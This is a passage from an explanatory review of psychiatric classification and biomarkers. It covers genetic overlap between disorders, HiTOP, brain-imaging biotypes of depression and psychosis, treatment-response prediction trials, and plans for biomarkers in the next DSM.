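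#### Misdiagnosis

If some patients in a schizophrenia study really have bipolar disorder, the study will pick up genes for bipolar disorder. We can work out roughly how much this matters. Suppose that two disorders have no genes in common and equally strong genetic effects, and that a fraction m of the patients in each group really have the other disorder. The apparent genetic correlation is then

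2m(1 − m) / ((1 − m)² + m²)

With m at 5%, the correlation is about 0.10. To reach the 0.67 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, m would have to be about 28%. Doctors disagreed about Boberg and colleagues' written cases often enough that such a rate is conceivable for a single assessment, but it seems too high for patients whom doctors have known for years. Grotzinger and colleagues also found much the same correlations when they left out the data from brief self-reported diagnoses.

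#### What remains specific

Genes also separate the disorders. Grotzinger and colleagues directly compared patients with different disorders, across 75 pairs of disorders, and found 412 significant genetic differences at 109 independent locations. Nearly three-quarters of the 412 involved schizophrenia, either because its biology is more distinctive or because its data are better. More than 99% were between disorders on different factors, partly because the team left out the three pairings of depression, anxiety and PTSD, which were too similar for the method.

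The five factors leave 87% of the genetic variance in Tourette's syndrome unexplained, the most of any of the 14 disorders. Some of the disorder-specific effects are easy to explain. Variants in genes that help the body break down alcohol affect the risk of alcohol use disorder in particular, and variants in genes for nicotine receptors affect the risk of nicotine dependence.

There is strong evidence that depression, anxiety and PTSD are not genetically distinct. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder overlap heavily but remain distinct. For many other pairs the overlap is modest, and assortative mating and misdiagnosis could account for a good part of it. The genetic results also have the same socioeconomic confound as brain scans. The internalizing and substance use factors both have genetic correlations of about −0.4 with household income, and the direction of cause is equally unclear.

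### Many causes and many syndromes

One genetic variant can affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Several processes can also lead to the same syndrome, as McGorry and colleagues argue in their criticism of the DSM. Dukart and colleagues call the combination the many-to-many problem.

One patient might carry risk variants that affect dopamine receptors, serotonin recycling and the brain's immune cells, while another with the same symptoms might carry only one of these. The known environmental risk factors for schizophrenia, which include malnutrition before birth, childhood trauma, drug use and some infections, act at different times of life, and most also raise the risk of other disorders.

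This problem affects RDoC as well as the DSM. Dukart and colleagues point out that two important receptor types, one for GABA and one for serotonin, are distributed so similarly across the brain that a map of one predicts about 80% of the variance in the other. Faults in the two could look virtually the same on an fMRI scan. If they did, a researcher who grouped patients by a circuit measure instead of by symptoms would still put patients with different faults in the same group.

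Dukart and colleagues infer that patients with the same symptoms but different mechanisms probably need different treatments. Sometimes they will, but many causes can converge on one process that a drug can act on. Paracetamol lowers a fever whichever infection caused it, and selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a class of antidepressants, help people with a range of disorders.

### HiTOP: starting again from symptoms

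If the biology is this complicated, one option is to leave it aside and organise the symptoms better. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), built by a consortium of researchers who specialise in the statistics of classification, takes this approach. They group signs, symptoms and problem behaviours that occur together into more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness. They then group these into broader dimensions, and those into six spectra, with the general factor at the top.

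A clinician using HiTOP would record, for instance, that a patient scores very high on insomnia, high on worry, average on suspiciousness and high on the internalizing spectrum overall, instead of deciding whether the patient has depression, generalized anxiety or both. A patient with four of the DSM's nine symptoms of depression, too few for a diagnosis, would get a score like everyone else. Comorbidity is no longer puzzling, because the model predicts that symptoms within a spectrum will occur together.

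McGorry and colleagues report that HiTOP has better reliability and predictive power than the traditional categories. Two of their co-authors, Roman Kotov and Robert Krueger, helped build HiTOP, but the claim about reliability is plausible because, near a cut-off, one symptom more or less changes a DSM diagnosis but barely moves a score on a scale.

Dukart and colleagues object that HiTOP assumes that clinical categories exist and that similar symptoms come from similar mechanisms. The first objection is odd, since HiTOP mostly replaces categories with dimensions. The second is fair, because two people with the same insomnia score may sleep badly for unrelated reasons, and statistics on symptoms alone won't reveal that. McGorry and colleagues also warn that dimensions built this way may not correspond to how patients respond to treatment. They consider neither HiTOP nor RDoC fit for purpose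 yet.

So far HiTOP has produced more that clinics could use, because it needs only questionnaires and interviews. Geneticists have found hundreds of variants and some of the cell types involved, which studies of symptoms could not have found. Their factors also look a lot like HiTOP's spectra, including an internalizing group and a psychotic group. This is somewhat encouraging for HiTOP, but it is not independent confirmation, because diagnoses can share symptoms. Depression and generalized anxiety both count poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating among their criteria, so anyone with a genetic tendency to those symptoms is more likely to receive both diagnoses. A genetic study will then find the two disorders related.

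Neither approach has yet given doctors a better way to choose a treatment. Smoller hoped in 2013 that the calcium genes might lead to one. In 2025 he was a senior author of the 14-disorder study, which still describes new or repurposed drugs as a possibility for future work.

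## Sorting patients into subtypes by brain data

HiTOP and the genetic studies sort symptoms and disorders, but a doctor choosing a treatment has to sort patients. The fourth step in classifying by mechanism is to sort patients by biological measurements. Researchers call a subgroup defined this way, instead of by symptoms, a biotype.

### How clustering works

Researchers usually look for biotypes with clustering, a set of statistical methods that put similar patients in the same group. They work in four stages:

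1. Choose the features, such as the strength of the connections between brain regions.
2. Combine the features into a few summary scores, because the noise in thousands of measurements from a few hundred patients would hide most real patterns.
3. Group the patients. In hierarchical clustering, every patient starts as a group of one. The computer merges the two most similar groups, then the next two, until everyone is in a single group, and the researchers choose how many groups to keep.
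4. Look for the same groups in new patients, and check whether the groups differ in something that played no part in forming them, such as response to treatment.

The computer will produce groups whether or not the patients fall into distinct types. Suppose it has to divide women into two groups by height, and their heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 162 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. The tightest split is at the mean, giving groups that average about 156 cm and 168 cm. That split accounts for 64% of the variance in height, and a second sample of women would produce nearly the same groups. But the women do not fall into two types, because their heights form a continuum that is most crowded at the dividing line.

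Researchers often judge a grouping by its silhouette index. For each patient, they take the average distance to the other members of the same group (a) and to the members of the nearest other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette value near 1 means that a patient is well inside a distinct group, and a value near 0 means that the patient is on a border between groups. Researchers can average these values over all patients and choose the number of groups with the highest average. Some number of groups will score highest even if the patients form no distinct groups, so researchers also need to simulate patients from a single continuous distribution, cluster them in the same way, and count how often the simulated data score as well as the real data.

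### Four subtypes of depression

*Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) reported four biotypes that seemed to predict who would benefit from a treatment. The researchers looked for them in 220 currently depressed patients from two sites, for whom at least two antidepressants had failed. Brain scans taken at rest measured about 33,000 connections per patient, and clinicians rated 17 symptoms on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression.

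The team kept only the connections that correlated best with the symptoms, fewer than 200 of them. *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* explains that without a step like this, differences in sex, age or brain size might overshadow anything related to depression.

They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of the connections and a weighted sum of the symptoms that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. This produced two pairs of sums. The first linked connections between the frontal cortex and the striatum to anhedonia and slowed movement, and the second linked connections involving the amygdala and nearby regions to anxiety and insomnia. The two sums of connections gave each patient two brain scores, and hierarchical clustering on those scores produced the four biotypes.

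Drysdale and colleagues linked the subtypes to treatment using data from 124 patients who received five weeks of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil on the scalp delivers magnetic pulses to the brain. The pulses targeted a region in the middle of the frontal cortex. The researchers counted a patient as improved if the Hamilton score fell by more than 25%.

| Biotype | Prominent symptoms | Improved after stimulation |
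|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anxiety, fatigue | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| 2 | Fatigue | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 3 | Anhedonia, slowed movement | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| 4 | Anxiety, anhedonia, slowed movement | 8 of 27 (30%) |

A model that used both connections and biotype was 89.6% accurate at predicting whether a patient would improve. A model that used only symptoms was 62.6% accurate, little better than the 56% accuracy of predicting improvement for everyone. In 30 new patients, the combined model was about 90% accurate.

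When the team scanned 50 patients again four to six weeks later, 90% fell into the same biotype. The biotypes also appeared in patients with other diagnoses. Of 39 patients with generalized anxiety disorder and no depression, 69% matched one of the depression biotypes, compared with 10% of 41 patients with schizophrenia.

These are impressive results, but all 124 patients in the treatment analysis received stimulation. Patients in biotype 1 may have responded better to TMS, or they may have been more likely to improve whatever the treatment. Only a comparison with sham stimulation could distinguish these explanations.

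### What failed when a Dutch team repeated the procedure

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied the same procedure to 187 patients with depression, anxiety disorders or both. They selected 150 of 37,675 connections and found canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.97, higher than the original correlations.

Correlations this high are nearly inevitable with so many variables and so few people. If each of 187 people had 150 random numbers, a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights chosen to fit any one symptom score, would have an expected squared correlation with that score of 150/186, or about 0.81. That is a correlation of about 0.90. The correlation can be even higher here because canonical correlation analysis also adjusts the weights on the symptoms, and because the team had already picked the most promising connections.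 Textbooks recommend 10 to 42 people per variable, and this analysis had about 1.3.

Dinga and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the symptom scores among patients and repeating the whole procedure 1,999 times. In 64% of the shuffled datasets, the first correlation was at least as high as the real one. The conventional test, which doesn't account for how researchers selected the connections, gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the same data. Under cross-validation, the two correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

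The evidence for the clusters was also weak. Dividing patients into three groups scored highest, but simulated data with no groups scored at least as well 45% of the time on one index and 19% of the time on the silhouette index. Leaving out a single patient greatly changed the symptom weights and moved other patients between groups. Drysdale and colleagues had reported stable clusters, but they checked stability only after selecting the connections and calculating the scores, so their test did not cover the least stable steps.

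This was not an exact replication. The Dutch patients were less ill (30% were not depressed at the time of the scan), a quarter had only an anxiety disorder, and they rated their own symptoms. Leaving out the patients with only anxiety led to similar conclusions, but the other differences remain. Dinga and colleagues also did not test the prediction of response to TMS. Their results cannot settle whether the original four biotypes exist, but they show that the original evidence was weak. The same method finds high correlations and a "best" number of groups even in data that may contain no real correlations or groups.

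Some of the original evidence survives. Drysdale and colleagues used scans alone to assign biotypes to patients they had left out of the clustering, and these patients had symptom profiles similar to those of the original groups. Dinga and colleagues accept that this would not happen without some real relation between connectivity and symptoms. They mainly doubt the division into types. If the chance of benefiting from TMS changes smoothly with the brain scores, then sorting patients into four types discards information, and two patients with almost identical scans could receive predictions of 80% and 20%. They recommend using the scores directly.

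Other teams have found different numbers of subtypes. *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2018) found three in 67 patients using a different method, and the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network reports a study of 1,148 patients that found two. The studies used different patients and features, so their counts need not match exactly, but if patients fell into natural types, the results ought to agree more closely.

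### Psychosis biotypes

The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network for Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), a research consortium, tried the same thing with psychosis. It studied patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychosis, or schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of both. It used recordings of the brain's electrical activity, eye-movement tests and cognitive tests instead of fMRI. According to *Volume and Tempo*, clustering these measures produced three biotypes, which reappeared in an independent cohort.

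The biotypes cut substantially across the diagnoses. *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes* reports that biological features did not map obviously onto the three diagnoses, even in large samples with many measures. Morris and colleagues describe a study of psychosis biotypes in which 28% of patients with schizophrenia, usually considered a disorder of severe cognitive impairment, did not differ significantly from healthy people on cognitive measures. Among patients with psychotic bipolar disorder, usually considered a mood disorder, 46% had moderate or severe cognitive impairment.

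It is harder to show that the biotypes are a better classification than the diagnoses. *Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* used scans of grey matter, which had played no part in forming the biotypes. The researchers trained models to tell each group of patients from 251 healthy people:

| Group compared with healthy people | Accuracy |
|---|---|
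| Biotype 1 | 0.70 |
| Biotype 2 | 0.65 |
| Biotype 3 | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.64 |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.64 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.59 |

The average accuracy was 0.64 for the biotypes and 0.62 for the diagnoses, so the biotypes were barely better overall on this test. The biotype 1 model was the only one that did not also pick up patients from the other groups at rates above chance. However, people whose brains looked more like biotype 1, including healthy volunteers, tended to have lower estimated intellectual ability from before any illness, so the model may partly be detecting general ability instead of a disease process. *Volume and Tempo* maintains that biotypes account for other kinds of measurement better than DSM diagnoses do, citing several studies.

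### Six biotypes and deviations from a norm

In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024), Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problems that Dinga and colleagues had found. They scanned 801 patients, 95% of them unmedicated, at rest, during tasks with emotional faces, and during a task that required holding back a response. They chose 41 measures of six circuits that earlier research had linked to depression and anxiety, instead of searching thousands of connections.

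They expressed each measure as a deviation from the average of 137 healthy people. This is a simple form of normative modelling, which works like a growth chart for children. A full normative model estimates the expected value and the normal spread for people of a given age and sex, and places each patient on that scale:

deviation = (patient's value − expected value) / standard deviation in healthy people

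If healthy 30-year-old women average 0.45 on some brain connection, with a standard deviation of 0.10, a 30-year-old female patient with a value of 0.30 is 1.5 standard deviations below average. The method does not require patients to fall into groups, and it lets researchers test whether patients with the same diagnosis deviate in the same places.

In this sample, patients with the same diagnosis were spread across biotypes with different deviations, and major depression was the only diagnosis whose frequency differed significantly between biotypes. A doctor would still need evidence that a particular deviation matters, because healthy people can have deviations too. If the 41 measures were independent, about 85% of healthy people would be more than two standard deviations from the average on at least one of them. The real figure is lower because the measures overlap.

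Clustering the deviations gave six biotypes:

| Difference from healthy people | Patients | Treatment finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger connections at rest in three circuits | 169 | Better with behavioural therapy (42% responded) |
| Weaker connections at rest in the attention circuit | 161 | Worse with behavioural therapy (26% responded) |
| Stronger response to sad and happy faces | 154 | None reported |
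| More activity in the cognitive control circuit | 258 | Better with venlafaxine, an antidepressant (64% responded) |
| Less activity in the cognitive control circuit and weaker connections when viewing threatening faces | 15 | None reported |
| No marked difference | 44 | None reported |

Unlike the Dutch clusters, these six were more distinct than clusters found in simulated data with no groups (p = 0.016). But the average silhouette was only 0.065, which means most patients were close to a border between clusters. The simulation also assumed a bell-shaped distribution, so continuous data with some other shape might have passed the test too. The groups changed only slightly when the team left out one patient at a time, but when it left out a fifth of them, agreement between the old and new groupings fell to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Tozzi and colleagues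 call this good stability, which seems an overstatement.

They also clustered their patients by the whole-brain connections that Drysdale and colleagues had used, and separately by only their own measures taken at rest. Neither set of groups did better than the simulation.

The treatment findings are the weakest part of the study. They come from 250 patients in two trials, one of antidepressants and one of a behavioural programme for people with both depressive symptoms and obesity. With six biotypes and five treatments there were up to 30 comparisons, so one or two would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the team found three. In 90% of the comparisons there were fewer than ten patients, too few to check the results on held-out data. Tozzi and colleagues ask readers to treat the treatment findings cautiously until someone validates them in new samples.

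### Choosing patients for a treatment

Some of the same researchers have since run a small prospective test. In *A Stratified Precision Medicine Trial Targeting Selective Mechanisms of Alpha 2A Agonism* (2025), Williams, Hack and colleagues gave guanfacine, a blood pressure drug that acts on the frontal cortex, to patients with depression who had both poor cognitive control and an underactive cognitive control circuit. Seventeen patients completed six to eight weeks of treatment. The depression scores of 13 (76%) fell by at least half, and 11 of those patients recovered almost fully. Activity rose in one region of the circuit and one of its connections strengthened, but activity in the two other regions did not change significantly.

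The patients knew they were taking the drug and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement must reflect expectation and the natural course of depression. With 17 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the response rate runs from about 50% to 93%. The trial also did not test the six clusters. Williams and colleagues chose patients by cut-offs on a few measures, which is closer to what Dinga and colleagues recommended than to clustering. They estimated that 27% of patients with depression have this "cognitive biotype", whereas the most similar cluster in the 2024 study contained 15 of 801 patients, or 2%.

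A second study, *A cognitive neural circuit biotype of depression showing functional and behavioral improvement*, followed 43 veterans with treatment-resistant depression through a course of TMS. Connections in the cognitive control circuit and performance on cognitive tests improved only in those whose connections had been weak at the start, as we would expect if TMS repairs a weak circuit. However, some of the change in the connections would happen without treatment, because people selected for a low score on an unreliable measure tend to score closer to average the next time. If the reliability is 0.4, a group that starts one standard deviation below average will be only 0.4 standard deviations below on the second scan. This effect does not directly explain the better test performance.

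No independent group appears to have reproduced either the four depression biotypes or the six. The psychosis biotypes have a better record because they reappeared in a second cohort, but the evidence for them comes mostly from the consortium's own research. None of these teams reports a doctor using biotypes to choose a treatment outside a research study. The guanfacine trial came closest, since brain scans helped decide who could enter, but every patient got the same drug. Singh and Thase (2025), in *Current progress in targeted pharmacotherapy to treat symptoms of major depressive disorder*, think circuit biotypes could make treatment more precise if clinics can feasibly use them. To test this for the cognitive biotype, researchers would have to randomise patients with and without it to guanfacine or a placebo and see whether the drug's advantage is larger in those who have it.

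## The search for biomarkers that predict treatment response

Psychiatrists have reported many biological signals associated with improvement, but few of their studies could show that a treatment's advantage is larger in patients who have the signal. This has not yet been shown for the cognitive biotype either.

### Diagnostic, prognostic and predictive biomarkers

A diagnostic biomarker indicates whether someone has a condition. A prognostic biomarker indicates how a patient is likely to fare whatever the treatment, and a predictive biomarker indicates how much better the patient will do on one treatment than on another. In breast cancer, tumour size is prognostic, while oestrogen receptors are predictive because drugs that block oestrogen work only on tumours that have the receptors.

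In depression, Singh and Thase put the average benefit of an antidepressant at about 15% beyond placebo. Suppose that 50% of patients respond to a drug and 35% to placebo, and that some marker splits patients into two equal halves, high and low. The same averages could come about in two ways:

| Type of marker | High, on drug | High, on placebo | Low, on drug | Low, on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
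| Prognostic | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Predictive | 65% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If the marker is prognostic, the drug adds 15 points for everyone, and a doctor should prescribe it to both halves. If it is predictive, patients low on the marker get only side effects from the drug. A team that gave everyone the drug would see 65% and 35% in either case and could not tell which kind of marker it had found. Drysdale and colleagues were in this position when they gave all 124 patients magnetic stimulation.

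### Why a predictive biomarker takes more patients

Researchers therefore need a randomised trial, and within it they need to find an interaction, meaning that the gap between drug and placebo differs according to the marker. That is a difference between two differences, and each of them comes with its own chance error. If N is the total number of patients, σ is the spread of their outcomes, and the marker splits them evenly, the standard errors are:

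- for the drug's average advantage, 2σ/√N
- for the difference in advantage between the two halves, 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average advantage, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many patients. An interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

With response rates of 50% and 35%, a trial needs about 330 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drug's average advantage. About the same number would be enough to detect the interaction in the table's extreme case, where all of the benefit goes to one half of the patients. If the drug instead adds 20 points in one half and 10 in the other, which is more plausible and still worth knowing, detecting the difference takes about 3,000 patients. Most drug trials in psychiatry are far smaller because companies design them to detect the average advantage.

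Researchers can manage with somewhat fewer patients if they analyse symptom scores instead of counting responders. But this makes main effects easier to detect as well as interactions between biomarker and treatment, so the interactions remain harder to find.

### Two large trials in depression

The International Study to Predict Optimized Treatment in Depression (iSPOT-D) was one of the largest attempts to find biomarkers that predict treatment response. Its researchers randomly assigned 1,008 adults to eight weeks of escitalopram, sertraline or venlafaxine. The first two are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), and venlafaxine also acts on noradrenaline. The drugs worked about equally well on average. About 62% of patients responded, and 45% reached remission, meaning they had few symptoms left. The trial could show which drug suits whom, but without a placebo group it could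 not show whether a patient needed a drug at all.

One team found a marker in the trial's electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. Women with relatively more alpha rhythm over the right frontal cortex did better on the two SSRIs. The team found no such link in women on venlafaxine, or in men. A result confined to one sex and one class of drug could easily be a chance finding. Tozzi and colleagues used patients from the same trial when they found that one biotype did better on venlafaxine.

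EMBARC (Establishing Moderators and Biosignatures of Antidepressant Response in Clinical Care) compared the antidepressant sertraline with placebo. *Psychometric Properties of the Concise Associated Symptom Tracking Scale* reports that it enrolled 309 people with depression at four US sites, of whom 296 entered the randomised comparison. *Towards causal inference-based antidepressant selection with brain and blood biomarkers* reports that 146 took sertraline and 150 took placebo for eight weeks. Those who had not improved enough then switched, from placebo to sertraline or from sertraline to another antidepressant, bupropion. The researchers took brain scans, EEG recordings and blood samples before treatment and in some cases again after a week.

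With 296 patients, EMBARC could reliably detect an interaction only if the drug's advantage in response rate differed by roughly 30 percentage points between the two halves of the sample. The trial therefore had a fair chance of finding a very strong predictive marker but little chance of finding a moderate one.

One of its clearest EEG findings was prognostic. *Neural Predictors of the Antidepressant Placebo Response* describes an analysis of 248 EMBARC patients, with the sertraline and placebo groups combined. Patients with more theta rhythm in the rostral anterior cingulate, a region at the front of the brain, had lower depression scores at week eight. In a separate analysis of 141 patients on placebo, researchers examined 283 variables and again found that more theta was associated with improvement, as was being younger, less depressed and less neurotic. Theta activity could help a doctor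 judge a patient's outlook, but it would give no reason to prefer sertraline.

Wu and colleagues did better with a machine-learning method that finds EEG patterns linked to improvement. They trained it on EMBARC patients and tested the signature on two independent samples of depressed patients taking antidepressants. They also tested it on patients receiving magnetic stimulation, to see whether it was specific to drugs. *Predicting treatment response using EEG in major depressive disorder*, a meta-analysis, reports that the signature generalised across the antidepressant samples and gives an R² of 0.60 for sertraline, meaning that the model accounts for 60% of the variance in how much patients improved (a correlation of about 0.77).

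That would be extraordinary for a brief recording of electrical activity, especially since clinicians' ratings of depression contain errors of their own. It is the best result in this literature, but it still needs a trial in which the signature decides who gets the drug. In *Transient frontal spectral events from EEG predict antidepressant response to sertraline*, Waller, Carpenter and Jones (2026) reanalyzed the EMBARC recordings with a new method that picks out short bursts of activity. Their model predicted how far depression scores changed but not whether patients counted as responders. They note that earlier EEG models have predicted response within single samples but have not yet significantly affected clinical care.

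### Genetic tests and inflammation

Doctors choosing an antidepressant can already order a pharmacogenetic test, which looks for variants in the genes for liver enzymes and other proteins that affect how a person processes a drug. Someone who breaks down a drug very slowly may get side effects at a normal dose, and someone who breaks it down very fast may get too little of it.

PRIME Care tested this in 1,944 US veterans with depression who were about to start or change a drug. Half of their clinicians saw the genetic results straight away, and the other half saw them only after 24 weeks. Oslin and colleagues reported in 2022 that seeing the results changed what clinicians prescribed. About 59% of patients whose clinicians saw the results straight away received a drug with no predicted genetic problem, compared with 26% under usual care. The effect on depression was small. Over the 24 weeks,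 remission was 2.8 percentage points more common in the group with early results, but the difference was no longer significant at week 24. The trial is good evidence that avoiding genetically unsuitable drugs helps a little, probably early on. The test did not measure biomarkers of the illness itself, so the trial is not evidence against them.

Inflammation is a more direct candidate. The liver makes C-reactive protein (CRP) in response to infection and injury, and any clinic can measure it cheaply. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) reports that about 27% of patients with depression have raised CRP and respond better to certain other antidepressants than to SSRIs.

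Much of the interest in CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, comes from two trials. Raison and colleagues gave 60 patients with treatment-resistant depression either placebo or infliximab, an anti-inflammatory drug for arthritis and bowel disease. On average the drug did no better than placebo. But among the 22 patients with CRP above 5 milligrams per litre, 8 of the 13 given infliximab responded, compared with 3 of the 9 given placebo, while patients with low CRP tended to do better on placebo. Uher and colleagues compared escitalopram with an older antidepressant, nortriptyline, in a partly randomised trial of 241 patients. On a 60-point scale, patients with CRP below 1 milligram per litre improved by about three points more on escitalopram, and those with higher CRP improved by about three points more on nortriptyline.

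This pattern would be useful to a doctor, because the better treatment depends on the marker. But the infliximab result rests on 22 people, and most of the difference would disappear if two of them had had the other outcome. The two trials also used different cut-offs. People with obesity tend to have higher CRP, so any apparent effect of inflammation could partly be an effect of weight.

### What a moderately accurate marker is worth

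Suppose researchers find a marker that predicts drug response only weakly. Out of 100 patients, 50 would respond to the drug. The marker has a sensitivity of 60%, so it selects 30 of the 50 responders. Its specificity is also 60%, so it wrongly selects 20 of the 50 non-responders. Of the 50 patients selected, 30 would respond, or 60%, compared with 50% without the test. Of the 50 patients left out, 20 would respond, or 40%.

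Whether this should change a prescription depends on the alternative. Assume that the two drugs have similar side effects and that the marker has no bearing on response to the second:

- If 65% of patients respond to the second drug, everyone should get it, whatever the marker says.
- If 35% respond to it, nobody should.
- If 50% respond to it, the doctor should give the first drug to the patients the marker selects and the second to the rest. Then 30 + 25 = 55 patients respond instead of 50.

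The test therefore affects the choice of drug only if the second drug's response rate lies between 40% and 60%, and even then at most one patient in 20 benefits. If the marker is prognostic, and the patients it leaves out also have a 40% chance on the second drug, nobody benefits. If no alternative exists, a 40% chance of response is still a good reason to prescribe the first drug.

The numbers are less favourable for remission, which Singh and Thase say SSRIs produce in 30% of patients. The same marker would raise the chance of remission from 30% to about 39% in the patients it selects. A marker would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each to raise a 50% chance to 80%.

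A weak marker can be more useful when the treatment is dangerous. Clozapine often helps patients with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can cause a life-threatening fall in white blood cells, and doctors may delay it for years. Even a marker that raised the estimated chance of response by ten percentage points might persuade a doctor and patient to try it sooner.

### How prediction models do on new patients

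Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A coin toss scores 50% and the invented marker above scores 60%, about as good as the best real markers.

Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of machine learning-based biomarkers for major depressive disorder*, tried to distinguish 856 people with current or past depression from 945 healthy people. Diagnosis should be easier to predict than treatment response, because patients and healthy people presumably differ more than responders and non-responders do. Every participant had a structured interview with a trained clinician, and the two German sites used matching procedures. The team trained 2.4 million models on polygenic risk scores and scans of brain structure, wiring, activity at rest and activity while viewing faces.

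Accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%. Winter and colleagues report in the study's preprint that combining every kind of scan did not improve accuracy, and neither did limiting the analysis to acutely ill patients, one sex or a narrow age range.

They also estimated how accurate the models would be if the measures were perfectly reliable, and concluded that accuracy would not improve substantially. That is debatable for the diagnosis. They put its reliability at 0.28, the DSM-5 figure for depression, and correcting for this with their formula would raise an accuracy of 61.5% to roughly 72%. The test would still misclassify more than a quarter of people, so their practical conclusion holds. Insel's point that a biomarker need not match a flawed category may excuse the result, but it does not identify a marker that works.

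Research on bipolar disorder shows that accuracy can depend on where the patients come from. *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders* trained models on scans of 853 patients and 2,167 healthy people from 13 cohorts. Accuracy at single sites ranged from 45% to 81%. It was 65% when the team pooled all the data, and 59% when the models were tested on sites they had not been trained on. The models were also more likely to correctly classify patients who took anticonvulsants, so they may have been partly detecting the treatment.

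The most direct test of treatment prediction comes from Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024). They obtained data on 1,513 patients with schizophrenia from five international trials in which patients took an antipsychotic or placebo. All five used the same symptom scale and measured outcomes at four weeks. The team gave its models 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and whether the patient was on the drug, and had them predict remission. It registered its plan in advance and tested the models in four increasingly demanding ways:

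| Patients on whom the team tested a model | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients it learned from | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after learning from the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Most published models are tested only as far as the second row. The drop from 0.60 to 0.54 removes more than half of the models' apparent advantage over chance. Other definitions of improvement and another type of algorithm gave the same pattern.

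Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The trials may have recruited different kinds of patients under one diagnosis, since one enrolled teenagers, another older adults and another people in their first episode. But models did little better between the most similar trials. The team may also have lacked the right variables, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on how a particular trial recruited and treated people. A model trained on a single trial cannot learn the effect of that context because it is the same for everyone in the trial. They doubt that brain scans and genetic data would improve the predictions enough, because they see little evidence for it so far.

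Later research suggests that the failure is avoidable. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* found that a model with 33 informative variables generalised after training on only 384 patients, while a model that also included many uninformative variables did not generalise even after training on 1,414. But it is hard to know before a study which variables will be informative.

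*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* trained one set of models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. The models predicted remission at three months with a balanced accuracy between 63.5% and 65.7%, and a version with eight or nine variables did about as well. They did predict outcomes in new and rather different patients, but from clinical and social information, not biology. They also predicted how patients would do on antipsychotic treatment in general, which makes them prognostic by the earlier definitions.

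### Biomarkers and the DSM in 2026

When DSM-5 came out in 2013, David Kupfer, the psychiatrist in charge of it, conceded that the profession had been telling patients for decades that it was waiting for biomarkers. "We're still waiting," he wrote (Kupfer, 2013, *Chair of DSM-5 Task Force Discusses Future of Mental Health Research*). Thirteen years later, a psychiatrist who served from May 2024 to August 2026 on the committee planning the next edition wrote in Nautilus that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker, apart from the proteins that doctors use to diagnose Alzheimer's disease.

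The American Psychiatric Association is nevertheless making room for them. Cuthbert, who led the RDoC workgroup, now co-leads the subcommittee on biology, whose paper is Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of DSM*. The proposed section for biological factors is mostly a place to put results that do not exist yet. Psychiatric Times lists four candidates that the subcommittee considers promising:

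- **The psychosis biotypes.** Patients with low background EEG activity may respond better to clozapine, though this needs confirming.
- **Polygenic risk scores.** People in the top tenth of scores have 2.3 times the odds of schizophrenia. If about 1% of people develop it, that is still only a little over 2%.
- **CRP**, for an inflammatory subtype of depression.
- **The cognitive biotype of depression**, which the subcommittee says responds poorly to standard SSRIs.

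None of the candidate biomarkers is ready to be used for diagnosis or prescribing. The subcommittee's next task is to write criteria for listing a candidate. How strict they are matters because, if the DSM lists CRP, clinics may start ordering the test for patients with depression before a large trial has shown that acting on the result helps. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the next DSM will be an online "living document" with no strict timeline, which would let the association add a marker quickly and remove one that fails.

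Some critics think the association should establish that its diagnoses are valid before it looks for biomarkers. A July article in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that if the diagnoses are not valid, biomarkers for them rest on an uncertain foundation. That objection is strong against diagnostic markers but weaker against predictive ones. If patients with high CRP did better on one drug than another in several trials, a doctor could use the result whether or not "depression" is a single illness. *DSM Issues* (2014) had already proposed, reasonably, that biological tests should enter the manual one at a time and only if they compete successfully on reliability and validity.

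Researchers have also begun to organise the search better. In January 2026 the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ECNP) launched a project to build a free online database of biomarker research on anxiety, depression and psychosis. The Wellcome foundation is funding the project for 30 months, according to ECNP's *Where are the biomarkers in psychiatry?* (2026). The database would be most useful if it included negative results, since journals publish fewer of them.

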